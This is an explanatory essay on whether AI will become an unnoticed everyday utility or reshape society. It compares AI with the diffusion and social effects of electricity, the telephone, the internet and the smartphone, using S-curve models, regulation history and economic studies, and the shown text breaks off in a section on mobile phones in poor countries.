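# Will AI become an everyday utility like the internet and the mobile phone, or reshape society?

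## Utilities, general-purpose technologies and S-curves

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, translating, programming or answering questions. Most people could first try it for themselves in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The internet and the mobile phone also started out as novelties, and most users now think about them only when they fail. AI may be just as ordinary in twenty years. Would that mean little had changed?

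Many people expect AI to become so ordinary that it goes largely unnoticed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that people will one day buy intelligence the way they buy electricity or water, "from us on a meter", as Nigam reported in *Sam Altman predicts AI to become a utility like electricity*. *The long road to a post-AI world*, a November 2026 opinion piece in Arab News, puts the start of a "post-AI" era at around 2040, but only by extrapolating from the pace of earlier technologies. Both forecasts are compatible with either small or large changes by then. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", do not mean that its effects will be small. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable.

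### Three meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" can mean at least three things. An everyday utility is a technology so common and dependable that its users stop noticing it. A metered commodity is a service that suppliers sell by the unit, where one supplier's product is a close substitute for another's. A regulated utility is a service that a supplier must by law provide to everyone on fair terms, often at controlled prices.

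The idea of an everyday utility as a technology people no longer notice owes a good deal to Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox. *The Computer for the 21st Century*, his 1991 article, attributes this to human psychology, since people who have learned something well enough stop being aware of it. They read a street sign, for example, without deciding to. Weiser found 22 electric motors in the shop manual of a typical car, and remarked that a very attentive driver might be able to tell when one of them started, but would gain nothing by it. His first example of a technology that has vanished in this way is writing, which changed society. A technology that people no longer notice may therefore have changed society a little or a great deal.

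It also depends on whose attention we mean. *"I" and the invisibility of infrastructure* quotes the sociologist Susan Leigh Star's observation that people who turn on a kitchen tap use a vast system of pipes and water regulation, usually without thinking about it. However, the engineer who maintains the pipes thinks about them all day.

Tap water is an everyday utility in any rich country, and nearly always a regulated one, but it is not a metered commodity. Many British homes have no water meter and pay a fixed charge, and households with a meter still cannot switch supplier. Petrol is sold as a metered commodity but is not regulated as a utility. British drivers buy it by the litre from stations whose fuel is more or less interchangeable, but no law obliges anyone to keep a station open in a remote valley, and no regulator sets the price at the pump. Drivers also remain aware of petrol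 and know what it cost last week.

Home broadband is an everyday utility, but most households pay a flat monthly fee however much they download. Its legal status in the United States has changed repeatedly, with no effect that someone watching a film at home would have noticed. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission put broadband under rules written for telephone companies. It reversed that decision in 2017 and voted to restore the rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the 2024 decision in January 2025.

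Altman's remark mixes the everyday and metered senses of "utility". They are easy to mix when electricity is the model, because household electricity is often a utility in all three senses. Metering a service does not by itself give customers a choice of supplier or a right to be served.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1995.

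The computer is a fair example of wide use. In 1991, Weiser could already point to computers in light switches, thermostats, stereos and ovens. The transistor is an example of steady improvement. The first pocket calculator cost $249 in September 1971, but the price fell to $100 by late 1972 and to less than $10 by 1981. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers (1983) attributed this fall to cheaper transistors, the most expensive component, and to mass production. The steam engine shows the effect on invention elsewhere, because engineers outside the engine trade used it to build steamships.

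That last property separates a general-purpose technology from a merely useful one. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, describe a loop in which a better engine or chip makes research more productive in the industries that use it, and their inventions prompt further work on the engine or chip. The loop also causes delay, because the technology usually needs complementary changes in skills, buildings, rules and working methods before its benefits appear, as factory owners discovered with the electric motor. Economists call the inventive part of these changes co-invention.

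Co-invention can fail, and a chart of adoption would not show the failure. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health-technology workers were more likely to cut their costs after several years. Hospitals without that local expertise had substantially higher costs even after six years, with little benefit.

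Adoption depends on a technology's particular benefit as well as the cost of adapting to it. A study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000 found that firms in large cities were more likely to have advanced internet systems, which needed expertise to set up, while email and web browsing were somewhat more common in smaller places. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to cities having the skilled people and remote firms having more to gain from cheap communication. They suggest that AI's particular benefit is cheaper prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information.

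They treat it as an open question whether AI is a general-purpose technology. It might be a new one, an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, part of a broader one called data science, or not one at all. They proceed as if it were one, pointing to rapid invention both among firms that make AI and among firms that use it. Being a general-purpose technology would not make AI an everyday utility. Many everyday utilities would not qualify as general-purpose technologies, including tap water, which is everywhere but has hardly changed in decades.

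### How use spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through a population, including how often people use it and for what. Rogers set out the standard account in a 1962 book, where he sorted people by how early they adopt something new relative to those around them.

| Group | Share of adopters | Rogers's word for them |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | first 2.5% | venturesome |
| Early adopters | next 13.5% | respectable |
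| Early majority | next 34% | deliberate |
| Late majority | next 34% | skeptical |
| Laggards | last 16% | traditional |

These percentages come from how Rogers defined his categories, not from a discovery about human character. He assumed that adoption dates follow a bell curve and divided the curve at its average and at one and two standard deviations from it (the standard deviation is a measure of spread). Any innovation that fits the curve has 16% laggards by definition. Rogers admitted that the scheme does not cover cases where part of the population never adopts.

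When the adopters in the bell curve are added up over time, the total forms an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Rogers explained this mostly by conversation. At first few people have the new thing, so few can recommend it. As their number grows, each of them tells others, much as an infection spreads. Past the halfway point, adopters have trouble finding anyone left to tell. Rogers considered the stage between about 10% and 25% adoption the most important, and thought that after it the spread was probably impossible to stop. This is hard to test because researchers mostly study innovations that did spread.

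The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted S-curves to the use of hybrid seed corn across the United States, by state and district. He summarised each curve with three numbers: when it began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) argued that profit explained most of the differences between the curves. Farmers switched faster where corn yields were high and each farm grew a lot of corn, because the new seed earned them more there. Measures of living standards did not help explain which states adopted the seed quickly.

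The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Griliches granted that personality and education might decide which farmer in a district adopts first. He also granted that the data could barely separate the effect of poor corn land from the effect of poverty, since poor land and poor people were mostly found in the same places.

His corn figures also show why it matters to distinguish diffusion from deployment, which means making a capability available to users. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so the later date doesn't show that southern farmers were slow to adopt them. Iowa farmers hardly ever planted all their corn land with hybrids the first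 time, so a count of users would have recorded them as adopters while most of their fields were still in the old corn. Such a count misses intensity of use, which is how much a user relies on a technology.

### The logistic formula

The usual formula for an S-curve, and the one Griliches fitted, is the logistic function:

f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the level of use at time t, and e is about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens, and r sets how steep the curve is. The date t0 is the inflection point, when growth is fastest and use is at half the ceiling. Rogers's verbal account leads to the same logistic curve if growth at each moment is proportional to the number of people who have adopted multiplied by the number who have not yet adopted.

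A hypothetical sensor sends a text message when a pipe leaks. Suppose that 80% of households will eventually own one (K = 80), that r is 0.5 per year, and that the inflection point comes ten years after launch (t0 = 10).

- In year 4 the exponent is 3, e³ is about 20.1, and ownership is 80 / 21.1, or 3.8%.
- In year 10 the exponent is 0, and ownership is 80 / 2, or 40%.
- In year 16 the exponent is −3, and ownership is 80 / 1.05, or about 76%.

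Ownership of the sensor takes four years to reach 3.8%, then rises by 36 percentage points in the next six. Growth is fastest in year 10, at ten percentage points a year. In the early years the curve is nearly exponential, so a ceiling is hard to find from early data.

In Griliches's study of hybrid corn, a slope of 1 meant that a district went from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years, and a slope of 0.5 meant that it took eight. The ceilings varied widely. Most of the Corn Belt was close to 100% hybrid by 1959, while the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota levelled off at between 30% and 60%, because the seed was unprofitable on poor land. Griliches also warned that a ceiling can move, for instance when breeders produce a better hybrid.

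### Users, capability and social effect

All of this concerns how many people use a technology, or how much of their land they devote to it. The curves for how capable the technology is and how much it changes social arrangements need separate treatment. The number of users cannot exceed the population, but no one can identify a similar limit on capability in advance, and there is no agreed unit for measuring social effect.

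Rogers's book describes a case where the three do not go together. The Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi, in northern Finland, lived by herding reindeer. Two herders bought snowmobiles in the winter of 1962–63. Others bought three the next year, then five, eight and sixteen, and by 1971 almost every one of the 72 households had one. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who had known the community since 1958, recorded the effects. A shopping trip to Norway went from three days by reindeer sled to five hours. But the noise and smell drove the reindeer half wild and they bore fewer calves, and families slaughtered animals to pay for machines and petrol. The average herd fell from 52 animals to 12. About two thirds of households gave up herding, while one family that had bought early came to own a third of all the reindeer.

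By 1971, the number of snowmobile users could hardly grow any further. Herders kept adopting more powerful machinery, with some using motorcycles in summer and a few rich ones using helicopters. Rogers wrote in 1983 that most families were out of work and living on state payments. Pelto's counts end in 1971, so they can't show how much of that came later. Still, anyone tracking only snowmobile ownership would have recorded its spread as complete and successful.

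Sevettijärvi's social structure changed, meaning the lasting arrangements of a society, such as its firms, families, markets, parties and professions, and who holds power in them. Rogers defines social structure more abstractly, as the "patterned arrangements of the units in a system", and was mainly interested in how it speeds or slows diffusion. But the spread of a technology can also change social structure, even when the technology is as ordinary as a flooded rice field. Rogers cites a tribe in Madagascar that moved on after each harvest until it began growing rice in flooded fields. Land ownership followed and brought differences of rank. The nuclear family replaced the extended clan, and tribal government changed.

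Researchers know far less about this curve than about the spread of use. In 1968, when they last made a careful count, only 38 of nearly 1,500 publications on diffusion dealt with consequences. The agencies funding the studies tended to assume that adoption was good, and a single survey cannot easily measure effects that take years to appear.

In Pelto's explanation, the herders never met to discuss where the snowmobiles might lead, and the first buyers gained too much for anyone to hold the rest back. This is a narrower claim than technological determinism, the view that a technology's design settles its social effects whatever people and institutions do. The Old Order Amish, a religious community in the United States, did choose as a group, turning down tractors and cars because they expected social harms to come with the convenience. Rogers agreed that the two are hard to separate, but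 by 1983 rising land prices were pushing Amish children into town jobs anyway.

With AI, by contrast, capability seems for now to be ahead of social effect. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, accepts that the technological change is comparable in scale to the industrial revolution, but calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Lambert, an AI researcher, had just taken a few weeks off for his wedding and found it would have been easy not to think about AI at all. This is one person's impression of one summer, and it concerns family, food, transport and entertainment more than offices or laboratories.

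## Electricity and the telephone, 1880 to 1960

In 1900 most Americans could ignore electricity. Electric lamps lit 3% of American homes in 1899, and 8% of homes in towns and cities, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machines. Thirty years later, motors made up 78% of that capacity, and about two thirds of homes had electricity.

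The telephone spread over the same decades as electricity and became as ordinary. But historians credit electricity with transforming factories and disagree about its effects on the home, while they have had trouble showing that the telephone changed daily life much.

### How electricity became a utility

Thomas Edison's company began selling electricity from a central station on Pearl Street in New York in September 1882. Its customers mostly wanted light, so the generators were busy in the evening and mostly idle by day. A station has to be big enough for its busiest hour, so generating more power at quieter times costs little extra. This is why the company was encouraging factories to buy motors by the mid-1880s (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

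Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, built a large electricity business in Chicago from 1892. He bought up small companies, sold daytime power to streetcars and factories, and cut prices to attract more customers. His meters recorded each customer's peak demand as well as total use, and he charged for both. Alternating current let one station serve a wider area. Steam turbines, which predominated by about 1917, cost less per unit of power the larger they were. American households paid an average of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1930, less than 4 cents in 1940 and about 2.5 cents in 1960, even though prices in general rose by about three quarters over those 30 years.

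So suppliers sold electricity by the unit almost from the start, and one company's current was as good as another's. But few households could choose between companies for long. In the 1880s and 1890s many cities licensed several companies, which sometimes ran separate wires down the same street. This was wasteful because electricity distribution is a natural monopoly, meaning one supplier can serve an area more cheaply than two. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, confirmed this in Kenya by varying the number of connections in an experiment and finding considerable savings from scale.

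A monopoly can overcharge, and the city governments that licensed electricity companies were often corrupt or had few engineers. In 1898 Insull proposed that states should set electricity prices and in return give each company a territory to itself. Wisconsin and New York put electricity companies under state commissions in 1907, and most other states followed within about a decade. They could do this because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1877 case about grain warehouses, that states could control prices in businesses "affected with a public interest". Electricity companies became regulated utilities, which had to serve customers in their territories on published terms.

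Commissions usually worked out prices from costs:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × value of plant)

A hypothetical company with plant worth $100 million and an allowed return of 6% may earn $6 million a year. If its running costs, depreciation and taxes come to $14 million a year, it may collect $20 million in total. If it sells 400 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 5 cents. One weakness of the formula is that a company can raise its profit by building more than it needs, as the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962.

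Another weakness was that state commissions had little control over parent companies in other states. Thomas Hughes's history *American Genesis* counts brokerage houses as part of the electrical system, along with dams, dynamos and lamps, and by the 1920s they were very important to it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that utilities had largely escaped control by town governments, which helped money flow into holding companies that ran regional networks. They consider this one reason power became cheap enough for factories to buy. By 1932, however, eight holding companies controlled about three quarters of the private industry. Insull's group collapsed that year, and many small investors lost their savings. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the sprawling groups and put wholesale electricity sales between states under federal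 control.

The duty to serve did little for farmers, because companies could refuse to extend lines to places where a mile of wire would reach only two or three customers. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans, mostly to co-operatives that farmers formed to build their own lines. The table gives approximate shares from the US Census Bureau's historical statistics.

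| Year | Homes with electricity | Farms with electricity | Households with a telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 35% | 2% | 35% |
| 1930 | 68% | 10% | 41% |
| 1940 | 79% | 33% | 37% |
| 1950 | 94% | 78% | 62% |

In 1920, electricity and the telephone had reached the same share of homes. During the Depression, the share with electricity stopped rising but did not fall, while the share with a telephone dropped to 31% by 1933. People gave up the telephone when money was short but kept their electricity, which suggests they did not yet depend on the telephone in the same way.

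Farmers had taken to the telephone early. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent companies formed, and some farmers strung their own lines along fence wire. By 1920, 39% of farms had a telephone, a higher share than among all households. By 1940, only 25% had one. Farm incomes had fallen, the old lines were wearing out, and a family with a car could drive to see its neighbours. The farm telephone is a clear exception to Rogers's rule that once adoption passes about 25%, further spread is hard to stop.

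In towns with competing telephone companies, customers of one company usually could not call customers of another, so many businesses paid for two telephones. AT&T, which had grown out of Bell's patents, argued for a single national system under public regulation, and largely got it. Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate telephone rates in 1910 and transferred that authority to the new Federal Communications Commission in 1934. By 1960 about 78% of households had a telephone.

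### Why factories took forty years

The delay between a technology's arrival and its benefits is clearest in factories. David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which he wrote because economists could not find the benefits of computers in the figures for output per worker. He wrote that observers in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. The shafts were usually about three inches thick, and leather belts carried their motion down to the machines. Devine reports that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the natural order of the work, and that all the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole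 factory, and workers in a large plant might have thousands of drip oilers to fill.

Most of the first factory owners to use electricity for power replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. The owners could now use power from a waterfall some distance away, but nothing on the factory floor had changed.

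During the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 workshops, and could switch off any idle shop. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. Fuel usually made up 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even a 25% saving cut the total by less than 1%.

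The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and factories could remove the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been, and daylight could come in through the roof. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so a new factory could be a lightly built single-storey building. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the old system.

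Engineers knew in 1901 how large the gains were, but most factories waited until the 1920s. The main reason, according to David and Wright, is that the old factories still worked. An owner with a sound four-storey mill and a paid-for steam engine would have lost money by scrapping them, and a motor on each machine was worth much less in a building laid out for shafts. The machines also had to change, and in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their range to take individual motors. Finally, power had to become cheap to buy. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919. Over the same ten years, motors rose from about 25% to 53% of the capacity for driving machinery.

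Some factories never changed over from shafts. A man who had worked in a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that it was still running its machines from shafts in 1962.

The effect on productivity came late but suddenly. Output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% between 1919 and 1929. Output per unit of capital fell by half in the forty years before 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. Nearly every branch of manufacturing improved, which suggests a common cause.

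Electricity was only part of that cause. David and Wright give equal weight to the labour market. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers. This suited the new factories, which needed reliable people who could learn a succession of routines, and American high schools were producing more of them. Electrification and the changes in the labour market seem to have reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

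By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as much as American ones did, but their productivity had grown more slowly. Output relative to capital and labour combined grew by 1.9% a year in British manufacturing between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. In American manufacturing, it grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to training, because Britain's apprenticeships were in decline and little had replaced them. Britain also had a weaker economy in the 1920s, with an overvalued pound and lost export markets.

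Their paper also warns against using this history to predict productivity growth. Computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as factory electrification had in 1900, but this similarity cannot show that a surge in productivity must follow, or when. The warning also applies to forecasts of AI based on electricity.

### The argument for structural change

The factory suggests how general-purpose technologies change social structure more broadly. People build institutions around the cost of basic activities, such as moving power across a room, sending a message or washing clothes. A general-purpose technology makes one of these activities much cheaper. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, describe computers as a fall in the cost of arithmetic. When an activity becomes cheaper, people do more of it, often in places where nobody had thought of doing it before. They gradually replace arrangements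 that made sense only at the old cost.

Most of this has to wait until the technology is in common use, because most arrangements involve other people. If half a grocer's customers have no telephone, he still needs a boy to go round collecting their orders. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign a lathe around a built-in motor while most of their buyers drove their machines from shafts. Owners of a rare technology gain an advantage, but they still have to fit in with everyone who lacks it. On this argument, a technology has to become ordinary before it can bring deep change, although becoming ordinary doesn't guarantee that it will.

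The argument implies that something will shift, but often not in which direction. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase noted that the telephone could make firms larger, by helping managers run distant branches, or smaller, by making it easier to buy from outsiders. The effect depends on whether the cost of managing or the cost of buying from outsiders falls further. Institutions also depend on law, belief and power, which may not change when costs do. And a believer can explain away any lack of change by saying that it hasn't come yet. The argument is therefore only worth much if it holds in cases where someone has looked for the change and might not have found it.

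### Electricity and women's work

Electricity made much housework quicker and easier. After apartheid ended in 1994, South Africa's national electricity company, Eskom, undertook to connect 300,000 households a year. *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman 2010; journal version 2011) examines whether this allowed more women to take paid work. It uses censuses from 1996 and 2001 to study 1,816 small rural communities in the province of KwaZulu-Natal, about a fifth of which got an electricity project between those years.

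Women's employment grew no differently in communities with an electrification project than in those without one. Dinkelman thought this comparison was misleading, because the existing grid served white towns and commercial farms, and the places near it were losing jobs for other reasons. She therefore compared flatter and steeper communities, using slope as what economists call an instrumental variable. Power lines cost more to build on steep ground, and a community on ground about ten degrees steeper was 8 percentage points less likely to get a project. If slope affects jobs only through electricity, any difference in job growth between flatter and steeper communities must come from electricity.

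By this method, electricity raised the share of women in work by 9 to 9.5 percentage points, from about 7%. In a community of typical size, this meant 41 women working instead of 18. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 5 to 35 points. The estimate for men was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Dinkelman suggested that electricity saved women time at home. The same method showed a 27-point fall in the share of households cooking with wood, but she had no records of how women spent their days. Migration may also explain some of the increase in women's employment, since the population grew faster where the power lines went.

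The result holds only if slope affected women's employment solely through electrification. Dinkelman checked 373 communities that already had electricity before 1996 and found no link between slope and later growth in women's employment. But Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020), in *Effects of rural electrification on employment*, repeated the analysis and found that slope was related to employment even in places without electricity, and also to roads, which could themselves bring jobs. They added that slope predicts electrification too weakly for the estimated size of the effect to be informative. Haveresch, Ankel-Peters and Bensch (2025), in *A Slippery Slope*, extended the criticism to other studies that rely on terrain, arguing that hills affect almost everything people do.

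Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a Kenyan experiment that offered households connections at randomly chosen prices. The newly connected households used very little electricity, and the researchers found no meaningful effects on economic or other outcomes in the medium run. The experiment is better evidence about cause and effect than the South African study, but a weaker test of the argument about costs, because a household that uses hardly any electricity still cooks and washes much as before.

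In the United States, where electricity was common and heavily used, household technology removed much drudgery without giving housewives much more free time, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Other people had done much of the work that disappeared. Husbands and sons no longer chopped wood, children no longer carried water, and households gradually stopped using servants and commercial laundries. A woman with a washing machine did the laundry she had once sent out, and did it more often, because standards of cleanliness rose. Figures compiled by the sociologist Joann Vanek in 1974 fit this account. Women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

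Cowan reckoned that a housewife in 1950 could produce alone a standard of health and cleanliness that had required three or four servants in 1850. This changed the social structure, since it altered who worked in a household and for whom, and it brought middle-class comfort to families who could never have afforded a maid. But it wasn't the change that advertisements had promised, because for decades families mostly used easier washing to have cleaner clothes rather than to work fewer hours.

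Vanek's figures are for women who stayed at home, so they cannot show whether appliances helped other women take jobs. The economist Jeremy Greenwood and two colleagues argued in 2005 that cheaper appliances could account for more than half of the twentieth-century rise in married women's employment. Their estimate comes from a mathematical model of household choices and depends on the model's assumptions. Their argument is compatible with Cowan's account, because appliances that let one woman run a household alone also let her run it after work.

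### The telephone and ordinary life

The journalist Graham Rayman recounts that some experts on cities said as early as 1902 that the telephone had made skyscrapers possible, because businessmen no longer needed to be at street level. Others in the telephone's early decades thought it would draw offices and government away from city centres. These predictions imply opposing effects on cities, as Coase's reasoning would suggest.

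Claude Fischer, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded in *America Calling* (1992) that nobody could prove such claims. He studied how people used the telephone up to 1940, drawing on advertisements, company letters, interviews and records from three towns in northern California. He found that the telephone "did not radically alter American ways of life". People used it to do more of what they already did, such as arranging church events and keeping up with friends. Women were especially keen users, according to a synopsis from the bookseller Powell's. The telephone companies at first discouraged social calls, but users changed the telephone's purpose by making them anyway, and the companies began promoting such calls once they saw the demand.

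Fischer's finding about family and community life counts against the argument for structural change, though his evidence has some weak points. A *Book Review* in the *Journal of Industrial Teacher Education* called his sampling questionable because he was selective about which documents he used. His study also stops in 1940, when only 37% of American households had a telephone, and according to the argument, most of the change should have come later. But farms and small towns had been using telephones heavily for decades by 1940, and if cheap conversation were going to loosen local ties, some sign of it should have appeared.

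By 1920 well over 150,000 American women worked as telephone operators, an occupation that had hardly existed in 1880 and that automatic exchanges later eliminated. The telephone let firms put their offices in one place and their factories in another, though the telegraph and the railway had already made this possible. It also made talking at a distance easier, but people's closest ties were mostly with those they could visit on foot, so it helped those relationships little. In a factory, replacing drive shafts with electric wires removed a constraint on the whole building. Electricity and the telephone may have had such different effects because of how large a difficulty each removed and how much people had built around it.

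### The objection from determinism

Historians are wary of arguments like this one because a well-known version proved wrong. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), Lynn White argued that the stirrup had led to feudalism. In his account, stirrups let a rider charge with a lance without falling off, so armoured horsemen became the decisive force in war. Because horses and armour were expensive, he argued, Charles Martel, who ruled the Franks, seized church land in the 730s and gave it to warriors in return for service on horseback. This arrangement gave rise to a ruling class of landed knights.

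Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the theory the following year, and Sawyer argued that White's evidence did not support his dates. Bernard Bachrach later pointed out that few eighth-century Frankish warriors' graves contain stirrups and that cavalry did not dominate Martel's campaigns. Other peoples had stirrups and did not become feudal. White had anticipated part of this criticism, writing that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", but his critics felt that the rest of the chapter treated the stirrup as having forced the Franks to change.

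The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a milder position in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner partly agreed, since a steam-powered factory needs a certain mix of skills and someone to co-ordinate the work, whoever owns it. But he argued that machines had this much influence mainly under modern capitalism, because competition pushed firms to adopt whatever was cheaper and governments had few means of guiding the result.

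The argument about costs still holds, but mainly for firms that compete. When an activity becomes cheaper, some arrangements become affordable and others wasteful, and competing firms that keep the wasteful ones tend to lose. The pressure is much weaker on families and churches, which don't go bankrupt for doing things slowly. This fits the evidence on factories and helps explain why Fischer found so little change in community life. It also leaves people room to decide how they use a technology. The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from their homes around 1910 because they thought calls would replace visits and spread gossip. They later allowed shared telephones in small sheds, often at the end of a lane, where a farmer could call the vet but was unlikely to stand and chat.

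## How the internet and the mobile phone became ordinary, 1990 to 2026

The telephone took until the mid-1940s, about 70 years after Bell patented it, to reach half of American households, while the smartphone reached half of American adults less than six years after the first iPhone went on sale. The internet spread almost as quickly. In 1995, 42% of American adults had never heard of it, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Internet & Tech*, and five years later about half were using it.

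### The adoption record

The share of American adults who use the internet rose from 52% in 2000 to 97% in 2026, according to surveys in Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). Pew's companion series, *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), covers cellphones from 2002 onward and smartphones from 2011 onward. The world figures below are estimates by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and come from ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026).

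| Year | US adults online | US adults with a cellphone | US adults with a smartphone | World population online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 68% | 66% | – | 15% |
| 2009 | 76% | 85% | – | just over 25% |
| 2019 | 90% | 96% | 81% | just over 50% |
| 2026 | 97% | 98% | 91% | 76% |

Worldwide, 84% of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone of some kind. Smartphones are harder to count, but the industry body GSMA estimated in 2023 that 54% of the world's population had one.

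The next table shows how many years each technology took to reach 20%, 50% and 80% adoption, counting from its first mass-market product. Figures for years before the Pew and ITU data begin are approximate.

| Technology | Starting point | To 20% | To 50% | To 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, US homes | Pearl Street station, 1882 | about 32 | about 42 | about 59 |
| Cellphone, US adults | first commercial network, 1983 | about 13 | about 17 | 25 |
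| Internet, US adults | Mosaic web browser, 1993 | 3 to 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Smartphone, US adults | iPhone, 2007 | about 3 | about 6 | about 12 |
| Internet, world | Mosaic web browser, 1993 | about 14 | 26 | not yet, after 33 |

Some of the acceleration people see from one technology to the next in numbers like these is real, but a lot depends on the starting date. In 1994, IBM sold a touchscreen phone that could send email. Counting from then, the smartphone took more than 18 years to reach half of American adults. The smartphone also had a head start, because most buyers were replacing a cellphone with a better one on an existing network, whereas a family getting electricity had to have the house wired. When Pew first asked about smartphones, in May 2011, 83% of American adults already owned a cellphone. Chatbots have a similar head start, since they run on phones and computers that people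 already own.

### An S-curve for the American smartphone

The logistic formula fits Pew's smartphone surveys well with a ceiling K of 92%, a slope r of 0.35 per year and an inflection point t0 of 2012.7, or about September 2012:

f(t) = 92 / (1 + e^(−0.35(t − 2012.7)))

For February 2019, t − t0 is 6.4, so the exponent is −0.35 × 6.4, or −2.24. Since e^(−2.24) is about 0.106, the curve gives 92 / 1.106, or 83%, compared with the 81% Pew found.

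| Survey | Pew's figure | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 35% | 36% |
| January 2013 | 51% | 49% |
| July 2015 | 68% | 67% |
| February 2019 | 81% | 83% |
| September 2023 | 90% | 90% |
| June 2026 | 91% | 91% |

The curve is within five percentage points of all 33 surveys. Growth was fastest in late 2012, at about eight points a year. It averaged fewer than four points a year between July 2015 and February 2019, and the figure has stayed at 91% since 2024. Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and postal surveys in 2023, which may explain some of the rise from 85% in 2021 to 90% in 2023.

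By Griliches's measure this was not especially fast. At a slope of 0.35, going from 12% to 88% of the ceiling takes more than eleven years, and Iowa's farmers did it with hybrid corn in about four. (He was measuring land rather than people, so the comparison is loose.)

The ceiling was also hard to predict. In December 2014 Pew found that 59% of adults had a smartphone, barely more than at the start of the year. A curve with a ceiling of 70%, a slope of 0.47 and an inflection point in early 2011 fits all the surveys up to that date about as well as the curve above. Someone who chose it would have put the ceiling more than 20 points too low, even with more than three years of data and most adults already owning a smartphone. The next survey, in April 2015, found 67%.

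American internet use stayed between 74% and 76% from 2007 to 2010 and appeared to have peaked, but it then rose by another 21 points. Much of the later growth came from older people. The share of Americans aged 65 or over who were online rose from 43% in 2010 to 89% by 2026.

Age also explains much of why smartphone ownership has levelled off below 100%. Smartphones are owned by 97% of adults under 50, compared with 79% of those aged 65 or over. Another 14% of the older group have a simpler cellphone. Smartphone ownership may therefore rise slowly as people now in their fifties grow old, even if nobody changes their mind about smartphones.

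### Why phones outran landlines in poor countries

Sub-Saharan Africa has never had more than about two landlines for every 100 people. A landline needs a wire to each building, so the cost per customer is highest where people live far apart. The same problem kept electricity from American farms until the 1930s. In many countries, a state monopoly also ran the telephone system, and applicants could wait years for a line.

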